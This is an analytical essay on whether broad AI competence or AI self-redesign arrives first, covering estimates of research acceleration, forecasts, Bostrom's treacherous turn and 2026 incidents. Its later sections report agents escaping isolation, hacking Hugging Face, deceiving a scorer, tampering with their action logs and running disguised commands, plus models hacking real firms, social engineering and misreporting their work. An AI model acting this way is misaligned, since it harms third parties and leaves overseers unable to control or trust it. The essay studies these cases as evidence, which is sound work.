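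In October, also before METR's assessment, the research organisation RAND published a review, *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026). It found that AI was already automating significant parts of AI research, but that no disclosed system set its own research agenda or designed its own successors. The review also found that it was unclear how much AI was speeding up the work, because nobody systematically reported how much computing went to AI-directed experiments or how much model improvement came from AI-generated ideas.

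METR's assessment partly answers the question of speed for one company, Anthropic. It also strengthens RAND's finding about autonomy, which covered only disclosed systems. METR examined data on Anthropic's unreleased models and also found that AI worked mainly as an assistant. Another company could still have a more autonomous system that neither organisation knows about.

GovAI, a research institute that studies AI policy, published *Measuring AI R&D Automation* in March 2026. In it, Chan, Padarath and colleagues argued that benchmarks may not reflect what companies have automated, and they proposed better measures. One is the share of research spending that goes to capital, such as computing, instead of staff. That share should rise if AI replaces researchers, but it would also rise if a company just bought more chips for its human researchers.

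Chan and colleagues also wanted to know whether automation speeds up capabilities research more than safety research. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divides its computing power between the two, but Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped this check partway through, before METR reached a conclusion.

### People still choose what to build

There is evidence from the companies that AI carries out research that people specify (step 3 of building a successor), but not that it chooses the research direction (step 4). The evidence that it helps researchers (step 1) and does the engineering (step 2) is strong. Claude writes most of Anthropic's code, and METR thinks AI assistance is probably the main reason the company's models are now improving faster.

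OpenAI's intern is at step 3, because it carries out research tasks that people define, often with help. Some of the work that Claude leads at Anthropic probably belongs at step 3 too, though leading a debugging job would count only as step 2. For step 4, METR heard of early signs that AI might soon make important contributions by itself. But OpenAI's staff still set the research priorities, and RAND knew of no system that set its own. None of the published evidence shows a system designing and training a better successor without help.

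Anthropic's progress may therefore have doubled while people still made the main research decisions. METR had accused the company in May of overlooking this possibility.

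## How long could the interval between the two abilities last?

If competence comes first, people will live with broadly able systems for a while before any such system can build a better successor unaided. They could use that time to find out how these systems fail and to agree on rules for the next ones, but only if it lasts for years. AI's help with research shortens the interval. Suppose the gap between the two abilities is six years of progress at the pace of 2024 and 2025. At twice that pace, which METR thinks Anthropic has probably reached, the gap closes in three years. If the pace doubles again after the first year, it closes in two, because the first year brings two years' worth of progress and the second brings four.

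Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* (2023) describes one of the first detailed estimates of this kind, made by Tom Davidson. He expected about three years to pass between AI that could do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that could do all of them. He expected clearly superhuman systems within another year. General competence falls somewhere between his first two points, and AI could do AI research by the second, so his forecast implies an interval of less than three years.

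### Research by AI on a fixed supply of chips

The basic model of the feedback takes an extreme case, in which AI does all the research and the company buys no more chips. Progress then depends on two things that pull against each other:

1. Software efficiency is how much a company gets out of a given amount of computing. When efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers of the same quality.
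2. Ideas get harder to find. The returns to software research, r, are the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles. One doubling of efficiency therefore multiplies the cumulative input by 2^(1/r).
3. It follows that each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the one before.
4. Twice as many researchers are now doing that research, so it takes 2^(1/r)/2, or 2^(1/r − 1), times as long.

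Each doubling takes less time than the one before if r is above 1, and more time if r is below 1. In the table, the first doubling is set at six months, a figure chosen only for illustration.

| | r = 1.25 | r = 1 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research needed, compared with the previous doubling | 1.74 times | 2 times | 2.38 times |
| Time needed, compared with the previous doubling | 87% | 100% | 119% |
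| Length of the fifth doubling | 3.4 months | 6 months | 12 months |
| Time for ten doublings (about a thousandfold gain) | 2.9 years | 5 years | 12.3 years |

Small differences in r have large effects after a few doublings. Taken literally, the formula gives infinitely many doublings in less than four years when r = 1.25. According to *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, probably no one in the field expects this, since some limit would stop the process first. Even r = 0.8 hardly means safety, because a thousandfold gain in twelve years without new chips would still be a very large change.

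The model includes increases in the number of researchers but not in their ability, which makes its estimates too conservative. It also assumes that doubling the number of researchers doubles the work done at any one time. If researchers partly duplicate one another's work, the later doublings speed up or slow down less than the table shows.

### What r might be

The most direct way to estimate r is to divide the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), whose lead author, Tom Cunningham, is an economist at METR, does this with rough public figures. It assumes that efficiency and research effort, in staff and experiments, both triple each year. Each doubling of effort then goes with one doubling of efficiency, so r is about 1, the border between speeding up and slowing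 down.

Other published figures give much lower or higher values of r. Cunningham and colleagues collected estimates of yearly software progress that range from 1.5-fold for pretraining small models to tenfold for the whole process of making a model. If effort triples each year, r is 0.37 with the lowest estimate and 2.1 with the highest. If effort only doubles while efficiency triples, r is about 1.6. The newest estimates of software progress are also the least reliable, because companies have published little since 2024 about how much computing they use to train their models.

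Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* puts r above 1 because it finds that AI software probably improves faster than the research effort behind it grows. If that is right, the first systems that can fully automate AI development could produce far more advanced ones within months on the same hardware. The paper measures research effort by the number of human researchers. By most estimates, computing power for experiments has grown at least as fast as the number of researchers, so counting it too would probably lower r somewhat.

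A claim that r is clearly above or below 1 therefore depends on which uncertain data set one uses. The value may also change in the future. AIs doing research might be better than people at finding ideas that save computing, or they might use up the easy ideas and then get stuck.

### From a doubled pace to tenfold labour

The basic model describes research without people, which no company has yet. For the present, when AI mostly assists, Cotra worked backwards in November 2026 from METR's finding to the amount of labour that AI must be adding. Her argument has three steps:

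1. A model's capability depends on the computing that goes into training and on methods that make the computing go further. Growth in training compute did not speed up, so better methods must account for all the extra progress. Suppose each used to contribute 1 unit a year. To raise the total from 2 to 4, methods must go from 1 to 3. If methods used to contribute twice as much as computing, they must go from 2 to 5, which is 2.5 times as fast. Cotra widens the range to 2 to 3 times, because the true speedup and AI's share of it are both uncertain.
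2. Finding better methods takes experiments as well as labour. If the two matter equally and computing for experiments grows no faster than before, progress in methods rises with the square root of labour. Methods that improve 2 to 3 times as fast therefore need 4 to 9 times as much labour.
3. Faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner, so labour has to keep growing just to hold the new pace. After several months of this, Cotra thinks the present figure may be about 10.

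She means that a tenfold gain would be as if Anthropic's researchers lived through ten days for every day that passed outside, and did everything at that speed, including reading and talking to each other. This is different from every researcher having nine assistants.

Cotra's starting figure may be too high. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez reports the philosopher Toby Ord's objection that Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run than its predecessors, and that larger runs usually bring a one-time jump in ability. Allowing for that jump, Ord estimates from the published scores that progress is about 1.4 times as fast as before. With that figure, Cotra's first two steps give a labour gain of only about 3. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replies that METR relied mainly on other evidence, which Anthropic redacted. METR did say that the redacted material made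 it take the doubling more seriously.

The answer also depends on how much progress comes from computing and how much from better methods. In the figures that Cunningham and colleagues use, training compute grew four- to fivefold a year and efficiency threefold, so computing contributed more. If computing kept growing at that rate, methods would have to improve about 3.4 times as fast to double the overall rate of progress, which would require nearly twelve times as much labour.

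Nobody knows whether labour and experiments matter equally. A company that spends its money well should divide it roughly according to how much each input adds, and one estimate puts researchers' salaries at about a third of the cost of developing earlier models. If labour has a weight of one third instead of one half, the gain in step 2 must be cubed instead of squared, and the range becomes 8 to 27.

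The allowance for ideas getting harder to find looks small. Suppose AI has so far put methods half a year ahead of where they would otherwise be. If r is 1 and efficiency used to triple each year, finding the next improvement now takes about 1.7 times the effort (the square root of 3), which means three times the labour if experiments don't increase. The range of 4 to 9 then becomes 12 to 27. If r is 2, it becomes 7 to 16. A tenfold gain in labour therefore fits better with high returns to research (a high r) than with the r of 1 that Cunningham and colleagues use.

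In the spring, most outside estimates of the labour gain were far below tenfold. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, cited an estimate by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research that AI made Anthropic's researchers about 1.6 times as productive, enough to speed up overall progress by 1.2 times. Anthropic thought that even a fourfold gain would less than double the pace. Cotra's steps, run forwards, give nearly the same result, with four times the labour doubling progress in methods and raising overall progress by a factor of 1.5 to 1.7. The dispute was about how much labour AI adds, and METR's report changed several people's views on that. According to Rodriguez, Greenblatt now says he was seriously wrong about this year's speedup.

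### What could slow the loop down

The constraint that economists discuss most is a shortage of computing for experiments. In 2024 about 90% of OpenAI's research computing went into experiments and other work that never reached a public product. If testing each idea takes a fixed amount of computing, extra labour soon stops helping. Cotra's square root is a milder assumption, under which labour can always partly replace experiments, for instance by designing smaller ones. Cunningham and colleagues describe one inconclusive attempt to measure how far it can do so. AI systems that do research also need chips to run, and a chip running one of them can't run its experiment at the same time. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research computing that runs coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months.

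Tasks that still need people could be a tighter limit. Kwa considered the strictest case, in which every piece of code needs as much other work as before. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, making coding instantaneous would then only double the amount of code, because the other work would fill the whole day. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code, so other work can't limit code that strictly. In a less strict case, where coding and other work still depend heavily on each other, Kwa calculates that an eightfold increase in code requires coding to be at least 23 times as fast. Other work may still strictly limit discoveries, since more code need not lead to more of them.

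Tamay Besiroglu, who co-founded a company that aims to automate all work, thinks limits of this kind rule out an intelligence explosion. In *AGI is still 30 years away*, a 2025 interview with Patel, he said the term was like calling the Industrial Revolution a "horsepower explosion". Engines mattered, but farming, transport, law and finance all changed along with them. This is a good argument about the growth of whole economies, but it is weaker against faster research inside one company, which needs chips and electricity to train its next model but doesn't have to wait for farming or the law to change.

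Long training runs limit the pace in a different way. In 1985 Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, imagined AI systems that do the research behind faster chips. If the first doubling of speed takes two years, the systems then work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after takes six months, and speed becomes infinite after four years. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* proves that this kind of runaway growth requires the time for each round of improvement to shrink towards zero, even if the gains per round keep getting larger. A training run that always takes three months therefore rules it out, however good the AI researchers become.

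The paper doesn't rule out very fast growth. It suggests that progress might first go at a human pace, then accelerate as machines shorten the loop, then continue at a steady machine pace and finally level off. If the machine pace were ten times the human one, a decade of progress at the human pace would happen every year, without an explosion in the mathematical sense. Some improvements don't need a long run, but a company that only rewrote its scaffolds would probably soon run out of gains.

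In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Burtsev (2026) derives a limit on the speed of self-improvement from the length of the development cycle. His reproduction number, like Yudkowsky's k, must exceed 1 for improvements to multiply, but it also accounts for research getting harder. If the number is 1.5, improvements multiply by at most 1.5 per cycle, so with a six-month cycle the extra gain takes at least ten months to double, however much the company spends.

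The difficulty of finding ideas may also rise unevenly. Suppose training a model has two parts that cost $1 million each, and AI can improve only one of them. Cutting that part's cost to a tenth lowers the total from $2 million to $1.1 million, and removing it only halves the total. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt, which ends unless AI learns to improve the other part. They expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, as in making a finished model run faster, and least in designing new architectures. The 52-fold speedup on Anthropic's training-code task is an example of the first kind of work.

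Situational Awareness' *From AGI to Superintelligence*, a 2024 essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, considers three possible bottlenecks: the need to run experiments, the tasks that still require humans, and the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. It concludes that none of them would definitively slow progress. METR's assessment partly supports this, at least for the coming year, though METR has little confidence in its view of the bottlenecks. If broad competence comes first, the money AI systems earn in places like offices and hospitals would also buy more chips, which would counteract all of these bottlenecks and shorten the interval even if AI didn't help with research.

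### Can the loop sustain itself yet?

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether progress would keep accelerating if a company stopped adding staff and chips. They use Epoch AI's capabilities index, on which doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points. If r is 1, the next doubling needs twice as much research, so the loop sustains itself only if a 4.5-point gain roughly doubles research productivity. They put the threshold at a productivity gain of about 15% per point.

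Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual productivity gain since coding agents appeared is about 9% per point. At that rate, 4.5 points raise productivity by about half. The next doubling would need twice as much research with only 1.5 times the effort, so it would take a third longer than the last. In practice, progress stays fast because companies keep adding staff and chips. The 9% figure comes from engineers' self-reports, and Cunningham and colleagues think the true figure has been rising, so they don't rule out that the loop could sustain itself in the near future.

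The threshold is as uncertain as r. If r were 2, the threshold would fall to about 8% per point, and even the September estimate would exceed it. If r were 0.8, the threshold would be about 19%.

METR's November assessment came out seven weeks after this calculation and doesn't overturn it. Anthropic's pace doubled while its staff and computing were still growing, and Burtsev shows that fast progress is neither necessary nor sufficient for improvements to multiply by themselves. The staff polls, in which the newest internal model gave about twice the gain of Mythos 5, don't settle the matter either. At a gain of 15% per point, productivity doubles in five points, so even if the polls were accurate, the loop would pass the threshold only if the newer model was at most about five points better than Mythos 5. The assessment is evidence against the view that a shortage of experiments would cancel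 out most of what AI adds. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, METR also sees a significant risk that further progress will bring even faster acceleration.

Measurements at one company might miss the point at which improvements begin to multiply, because companies learn from each other. Suppose that each improvement at either of two companies leads, on average, to 0.6 further improvements at the same company and 0.5 at the other. Improvements would die out at either company alone, but they multiply across the two because each one leads to 1.1 more.

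The acceleration could also be narrow. Cunningham and colleagues separate the abilities that improve algorithms from those useful in the wider economy, and the feedback loop requires only the first kind. If a lack of training data limited progress in most other work, AI research could speed up for years while competence in other fields grew slowly. Under this research-first ordering, there would be no interval of broad competence in which to prepare.

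### When might a system build its successor unaided?

Published forecasts differ partly because they refer to different events. In May, Clark (2026) wrote in *Automating AI Research* about a model that trains its own successor from end to end. Kwa uses a simple model, summarised in METR's *Notes*, to forecast when AI will do 99% of AI research and development. Others forecast when systems will be far better than people at everything, presumably including designing new minds.

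| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Event | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and Besiroglu (Patel) | 2025 | Artificial general intelligence | 2045 or later |
| Kwa (METR) | February 2026 | 99% automation of AI research and development | About 2032 |
| AI Futures default model (Todd) | Spring 2026 | Takeoff | About two years later |
| Clark | May 2026 | A model trains its successor end to end | Not in 2026, possibly within one to two years |
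| OpenAI (The Indian Express) | A target, repeated in autumn 2026 | An AI researcher that can advance deep learning and alignment | March 2028 |
| Cotra | November 2026 | Superintelligence, if the acceleration compounds | Within a year, by what she calls naive extrapolation |
| Shlegeris (Rodriguez) | November 2026 | Superintelligence | About a one in three chance within a year |

The event Clark forecasts is the closest to unaided successor-building. The Decoder reported in May that he put the chance of a model building its successor without human involvement at about 30% by 2027 and 60% by the end of 2028. He expects the first demonstration to involve a model well behind the best ones. The demonstration would count as unaided successor-building only if the new model was better than the one that built it.

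OpenAI's target is easier to meet because a system could advance deep learning while people still decided what it should work on, as they do for the company's research intern. The 99% in Kwa's forecast could also leave the choice of direction to people, since that choice takes very little of a laboratory's working time. Ege Erdil and Besiroglu, by contrast, give a date for a much broader achievement, so AI research could be automated earlier than that date, although they don't expect an explosion to follow. They also spoke more than a year before METR examined Anthropic's records.

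The shortest forecasts depend on the feedback continuing to strengthen. Cotra's extrapolation holds if each gain in capability keeps adding labour faster than ideas get harder to find, but Cunningham and colleagues found in September that this condition was not met. Shlegeris and Greenblatt changed their minds because of METR's report, presumably without seeing the redacted evidence, so their revisions show that the report's conclusion surprised informed people but do not independently confirm it.

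These forecasts don't give a separate date for general competence, so they aren't forecasts of the interval. Today's systems still fail at much ordinary office work. If they became generally competent in 2027, OpenAI's target would leave at most 15 months before an automated researcher, assuming that researcher needed no direction. Kwa's date would leave about five years. Either period could be longer if a company or a government held back the last step.

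## What warning signs does each ordering predict, and which have appeared?

People can prepare during an interval of broad competence only if they know they are in one. Companies might not tell them, or might not know themselves, so people have to judge from signs such as what AI is used for, how the systems misbehave and how quickly better ones appear. It is fairer to derive these signs from the arguments for each ordering, most of which predate the events of 2026, because it is easy to look back at those events and decide that a favourite ordering predicted them.

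### What each ordering predicts

In the redesign-first ordering, the decisive system is poor at most things but good at improving its own code. Outsiders would see almost no warning signs. Few customers would pay for the system, so it would leave little trace in the economy. The project could also be small, because the system would gradually take over the design work and its gains would come from better code instead of more chips. Inside the project, the system's abilities would rise in jumps that the staff couldn't fully explain, since they hadn't made the changes. The clearest sign would be a system that rewrites its own core design, such as its architecture or way of learning, and works better afterwards.

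The competence-first ordering predicts years of visible economic use. Broadly able systems are worth money long before they can build a successor, so companies would sell them while people still directed the design of new ones. The ordering also predicts misbehaviour in systems that people designed and trained. Training rewards whatever scores well, and a system with many skills can find ways to score well that its developers never intended. It might mislead the person who checks its work, cheat on a test or use an account without permission.

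Misbehaviour is evidence for the competence-first ordering when it draws on many different skills, including dealing with people, or appears in many kinds of work. Cheating alone is not a sign of broad competence. In EURISKO, a rule raised its own score by listing itself as the source of other rules' discoveries, yet the program could do very little else.

In the research-first ordering, the company that automates research would benefit first. Its unreleased models would pull further ahead of the ones it sells, because each generation would speed up work on the next. Capabilities would also improve faster than growth in computing power could explain, because the company's methods would be improving too. The same models might remain mediocre at law or hospital administration. Anyone could observe this last sign, but only the company would have good evidence of the other two.

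### Smoke without an alarm

Yudkowsky argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) that no sign would settle the matter in advance. He began with a 1968 experiment in which Latané and Darley asked students to fill in a questionnaire in a room that slowly filled with smoke. Students who were alone reacted to the smoke 75% of the time, but students sitting with two actors who ignored it reacted only 10% of the time. Yudkowsky's explanation is that people are afraid of looking foolish. Smoke under a door is better evidence of a fire than an alarm is, but people can leave without embarrassment when an alarm sounds because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it.

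He expected AI to produce warning signs but no unmistakable alarm, partly because even the people closest to a breakthrough often fail to see it coming. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he oversaw the first one. Outsiders are even less able to predict the date, because it depends on what the best-informed project knows, not what the average researcher knows. People can also explain away each achievement. When a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, they learned something about AI, but also that chess needed less intelligence than they had thought.

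Yudkowsky once asked a panel of prominent researchers, most of whom agreed that general AI was far off, to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them made tentative suggestions. One was a robot that puts away the dishes from a dishwasher without breaking them, which was a good choice, since language models still did badly at dishwasher tasks with a simulated robot in November 2026. Yudkowsky took the silence as a sign that people who can't say what AI will be unable to do in two years have little basis for confidence about what it will be unable to do in ten.

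Later events mostly support him. *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?*, an online explainer, lists chess, Go, the Turing test and making art among the achievements people had proposed as alarms. AI systems managed them all, but there was still no general agreement that AGI was close. The explainer uses "fire alarm" only for a sign that people widely accept as meaning AGI is near, and "warning shot" for an event like an AI trying to break out of a laboratory. A warning shot can reveal a danger even if people still disagree about when AGI will arrive.

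If Yudkowsky is right, the lack of an agreed sign is poor evidence that powerful AI is far away. The strength of that evidence depends on how likely a sign would be. Suppose there is a 10% chance that some project is close to decisive self-redesign, that such a project would show outsiders a sign 30% of the time, and that a false sign would appear 5% of the time if there were no such project. If no sign appears, the chance that such a project exists falls only to about 7.6%. If the project would show a sign 90% of the time, the chance falls to about 1.2%. The absence of signs is therefore weak evidence for or against the redesign-first ordering, which predicts few signs, but it would be strong evidence against the competence-first ordering, under which broadly able systems should be at work in plain view.

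### The treacherous turn

Yudkowsky's essay is about signs that people see and argue over. Bostrom worried about a system that shows no signs because it has a reason to behave well. *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an extract from his 2014 book, describes what he calls the treacherous turn:

1. AI systems come to operate trains, cars and military drones. There are occasional accidents, such as a driverless truck hitting oncoming traffic, but smarter systems have fewer of them.
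2. People conclude from the statistics that smarter AI is safer AI.
3. Researchers test a seed AI in a sandbox, a computing environment sealed off from the outside world. The smarter it gets, the better it behaves.
4. They let it out. Once it is strong enough, it acts on its own goals without any warning.

The Alignment Forum's entry *Treacherous Turn* explains that an agent that can't yet take what it wants or resist being shut down gets more by cooperating. The agent needn't have planned this from the start. In another of Bostrom's examples, an AI whose goal is always to make its sponsor happy gives helpful answers and earns money until it becomes intelligent enough to put electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain. Bostrom adds that an AI might even malfunction in a way meant to make the engineers who examine the failure trust their next system more.

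Good behaviour while a system is weak is some evidence that it will behave well when strong, although people often summarise the argument as saying that it is none. Suppose developers think there is an 80% chance that their system is safe. If it is unsafe, there is an even chance that it will fail their tests or that it will behave well because it knows it is being watched. When it passes every test, the chance that it is safe rises from 80% to about 89%. Another thousand tests of the same kind would leave the figure at 89%, since a safe system and an unsafe one that behaves well when watched would both pass them all. To become more confident, developers would need different evidence, for example from reading the system's reasoning or from watching it when it believes nobody is looking.

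Bostrom's system is a seed AI, but a broadly competent system that can't redesign itself could also behave well only until it was strong enough to stop. The two orderings differ in how many chances people would have to notice the pretense. If the ability to redesign comes first, a system might go from weak to overwhelmingly powerful in a few rounds of changes. If broad competence comes long before that ability, there would be many systems of middling ability, and some of them would probably misbehave too early or pretend unconvincingly.

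### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. It had isolated the agents from the internet and, in most cases, from each other, but they got around both restrictions and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) describes the two main accounts of the incident, a report by OpenAI and an analysis by METR and Redwood Research. OpenAI had asked METR and Redwood Research to look only at events between 7 and 13 July.

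Cotra, one of the outside investigators, recalls in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* expecting to find a few agents that had escaped separately. Instead, about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board in less than a week, and about 700 of them had joined the attack. They ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They later gained control of part of OpenAI's own systems.

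The agents were trying to do well on the test. Greenblatt (2026) summarises the investigators' finding that within four hours the agents had a way to produce the right answer to any task without solving it. But they believed the scoring program would also check how they had found the answer, so they spent days looking for ways to deceive it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company's version of the scorer made no such check, so this work gained the agents nothing. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on the board.

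Some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group. Others tampered with the records of their actions. In about 7% of the transcripts the investigators had, an agent appeared to run one command while actually running another.

The competence-first ordering predicts these kinds of misbehaviour in models that people designed and trained. The agents needed planning, negotiation and division of labour as well as technical skill. But hacking is close to programming, where the research-first ordering also predicts AI will be strongest, so the incident doesn't show how the same models would behave in a job that doesn't involve code. It is poor evidence for the redesign-first ordering, because the agents were trying to improve their score, not their design. They may have influenced their own development, though neither they nor anyone else planned it. OpenAI found that training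 had sometimes rewarded similar tricks, which would have made later versions of the model more inclined to use them.

The incident also shows that warning signs can be open to dispute, even inside the project. According to CyberScoop's *Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*, OpenAI traced the behaviour to more than two months before the break-in. A team noticed an agent using a message board in late May. Axios reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert about suspicious activity on 27 June, and the staff on duty decided that the test could continue. OpenAI says the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July didn't know about the message board or grasp how serious it was. This failure of communication is more ordinary than the fear of embarrassment in Yudkowsky's argument, but it has the same effect.

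People disagreed about what the incident meant. OpenAI called it a "warning shot" for itself and the world. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had been fairly cautious while it worked out what it could do. Both descriptions may be accurate, because an agent that doesn't intend harm can still be dangerous if it treats other people's computers as part of its test.

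### Other incidents in 2026

Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* describes four incidents that Anthropic disclosed between July and September, all from security tests in which someone had mistakenly connected a model to the internet. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 read a stranger's personal information after its attempts to abort had failed. Opus 4.7 attacked a real business whose name resembled that of its fictional target, and deleted records there. An internal research model broke into unrelated accounts before stopping, and Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that real systems installed. Tribune Online's *What Happens When Autonomous AI Agents Go Rogue?* lists a similar case from May, when one of Google's Gemini models broke into three companies through a misconfigured test. Meta also said after the July attack that a model had hacked real systems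 during pre-release testing.

Human error contributed more to the Anthropic and Google cases than to OpenAI's, where the agents found their own way out. A model told to attack a made-up company may be confused when it reaches a real one with a similar name. These cases are better evidence that models have become capable of serious harm than that they knowingly act without permission.

Misbehaviour that involves people is better evidence about breadth. In August, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that models from Anthropic and OpenAI had tried social engineering, which means manipulating people to get access or information. It recorded 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. These counts aren't rates, and they are comparable only if both models had similar numbers of runs. Tribune Online also lists a false anonymous tip about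 a homicide that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police. On 18 November, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to someone who had no right to it, though the agent never ran them. OpenAI suspects the cause was training meant to help models resist malicious instructions, but it isn't sure.

OpenAI had already shelved one model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of such behaviour. It had planned to release the model in October, but announced in late September that it had not met the company's standards. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests, sometimes gave an inaccurate account of what it had done, and went beyond the tasks it had permission for without checking back. The inaccurate accounts may not have been deliberate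 lies, but they would still mislead a user who relied on them.

Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reports that the shelved model was better than its predecessor at finishing complicated tasks. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described the difficulty as one of balance. An agent that pushes through obstacles is more useful than one that gives up, but some obstacles are there for a reason. In Bostrom's scenario, the public sees accidents decline as AI becomes smarter. OpenAI instead found that its more capable model was worse at respecting limits. This is a better situation than the one Bostrom feared, because the tests caught the problem before release.

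OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures that the company's usual pre-release tests missed. They appeared when staff began to use a model trained for very long tasks, and OpenAI suspended access until it had built new tests and better monitoring. In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, Mowshowitz quotes the company's remark that in one such situation earlier models had been less persistent, had found no way around the restrictions and had given up. He objects that a model which looks for a way out and fails is not safe. The earlier models had stayed within their restrictions partly because they weren't capable enough to get around them. This is a simple version of Bostrom's warning that doesn't require the model to scheme.

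The frequency of incidents is hard to measure. Hindustan Times reports that the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research organisation, counted 11.3 loss-of-control incidents a day in the 30 days up to 7 August, or about 340 in total. The previous peak was 10.5 a day in March. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* cites a stricter list by the company Manifold Security, which has only 59 incidents from July 2025 to September 2026. The two lists evidently count different things, and both would grow if more people used agents or more journalists wrote about them.

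### What outsiders don't see

Manifold found that companies took a median of 70 days to disclose an incident. Only 12% of the disclosures identified the exact model, and 24% fully explained the cause. The list can't include undisclosed incidents, so the true delay is probably longer. In early December, finding few or no disclosed incidents from October and November would therefore be very weak evidence that few had occurred.

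Some incidents become public only because outsiders find them. In September, researchers led by a group called the Nightingale Collective reported about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a German wiki for software developers, which had received about 20 edits in the previous ten years. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI then acknowledged it had not disclosed the episode and promised rules for reporting such behaviour. An unusual result on a company's own computers would be even easier to leave unreported than posts on a public website.

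Signs of the research-first ordering are hidden in the same way. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in a September essay on OpenAI's website that internal results gave him a "strong expectation" that progress could continue at its present speed into recursive self-improvement. Outsiders can't check those results. On the same day, the company announced that its researchers now got 3.1 days of machine work for every day of their own, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. That figure doesn't measure how much the machines' work contributes.

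The model mainly responsible for the July incident was a research model that OpenAI had no plans to release. This shows that companies can have models the public doesn't see, but it isn't evidence of a large lead over released models, because the research model was similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. Detecting a growing lead would take several comparisons over time, and companies rarely publish scores for unreleased models.

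### The signs so far

| Sign | Ordering that predicts it | Seen by December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Little public sign before the decisive change | Redesign-first | Unknown. The large companies have produced many signs, but a hidden project might produce none |
| A small project in the lead | Redesign-first | No. The leading models come from large companies with thousands of chips |
| Unexplained jumps in ability | Redesign-first | Not clearly. Claude Mythos Preview was a jump, but a larger training run may explain it |
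| Systems rewriting their own core design | Redesign-first | No. Agents have improved their scaffolds, and people set the limits on any change to the models |
| Wide economic use while people direct the design of new models | Competence-first | Yes |
| Deception, gaming of tests and acting outside permission | Competence-first, especially if it occurs in many fields | Yes, though the most serious cases involved hacking |
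| A growing lead of internal over released models | Research-first | Partly. Companies have stronger internal models, but there is little evidence that the lead is growing |
| Faster progress without a matching rise in computing power | Research-first | Probably, at Anthropic |

The absence of some redesign-first signs is stronger evidence than the absence of others. AI companies like to announce that their models help to build themselves, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.3-Codex, so a company whose model had redesigned its own way of learning would probably have announced that too. The lack of any such announcement is fairly good evidence that this hasn't happened at those companies, but much weaker evidence that it hasn't happened in a secret project.

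### Signs that fit more than one ordering

A sign supports an ordering only if it is more likely under that ordering than under the others. Suppose wide economic use has a 90% chance of appearing under the competence-first ordering and a 60% chance under the research-first ordering, where coding tools would also sell well. Seeing it multiplies the odds of competence-first by only 1.5. Three independent signs of that strength would multiply them by about 3.4. But the signs of 2026 are not independent, since the same few companies and models produced the revenue, the incidents and the faster progress.

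Economic use of AI barely counts against the redesign-first ordering, because in Bostrom's story AI systems run trains and cars before anyone tests the seed AI. His story also includes accidents, but they come from poor judgment and decline as the systems improve. The agents at OpenAI caused trouble by being resourceful, which fits his story less well.

The research-first signs are ambiguous too. Faster progress at Anthropic and the growing share of code that AI writes fit the competence-first ordering just as well. A company's internal models can also move ahead of its public ones for reasons unrelated to automated research. For example, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because it was not safe enough, which widened the gap between its internal and public models. The gap narrowed when OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

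Incidents outside software would better distinguish between the orderings, but those so far are weak evidence of broad competence. Sending the police a false tip, for example, takes little skill. The evidence would be stronger if agents in ordinary jobs deceived experienced colleagues for weeks in ways that required a real understanding of the work.

### Does early misbehaviour mean the worst danger comes early?

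The agents at OpenAI misbehaved before any system could build a successor unaided, but the harm was limited. A more serious loss of control could still depend on AI systems taking over the design of new ones. Cotra thinks the July incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", and the route she describes goes through the AI company itself:

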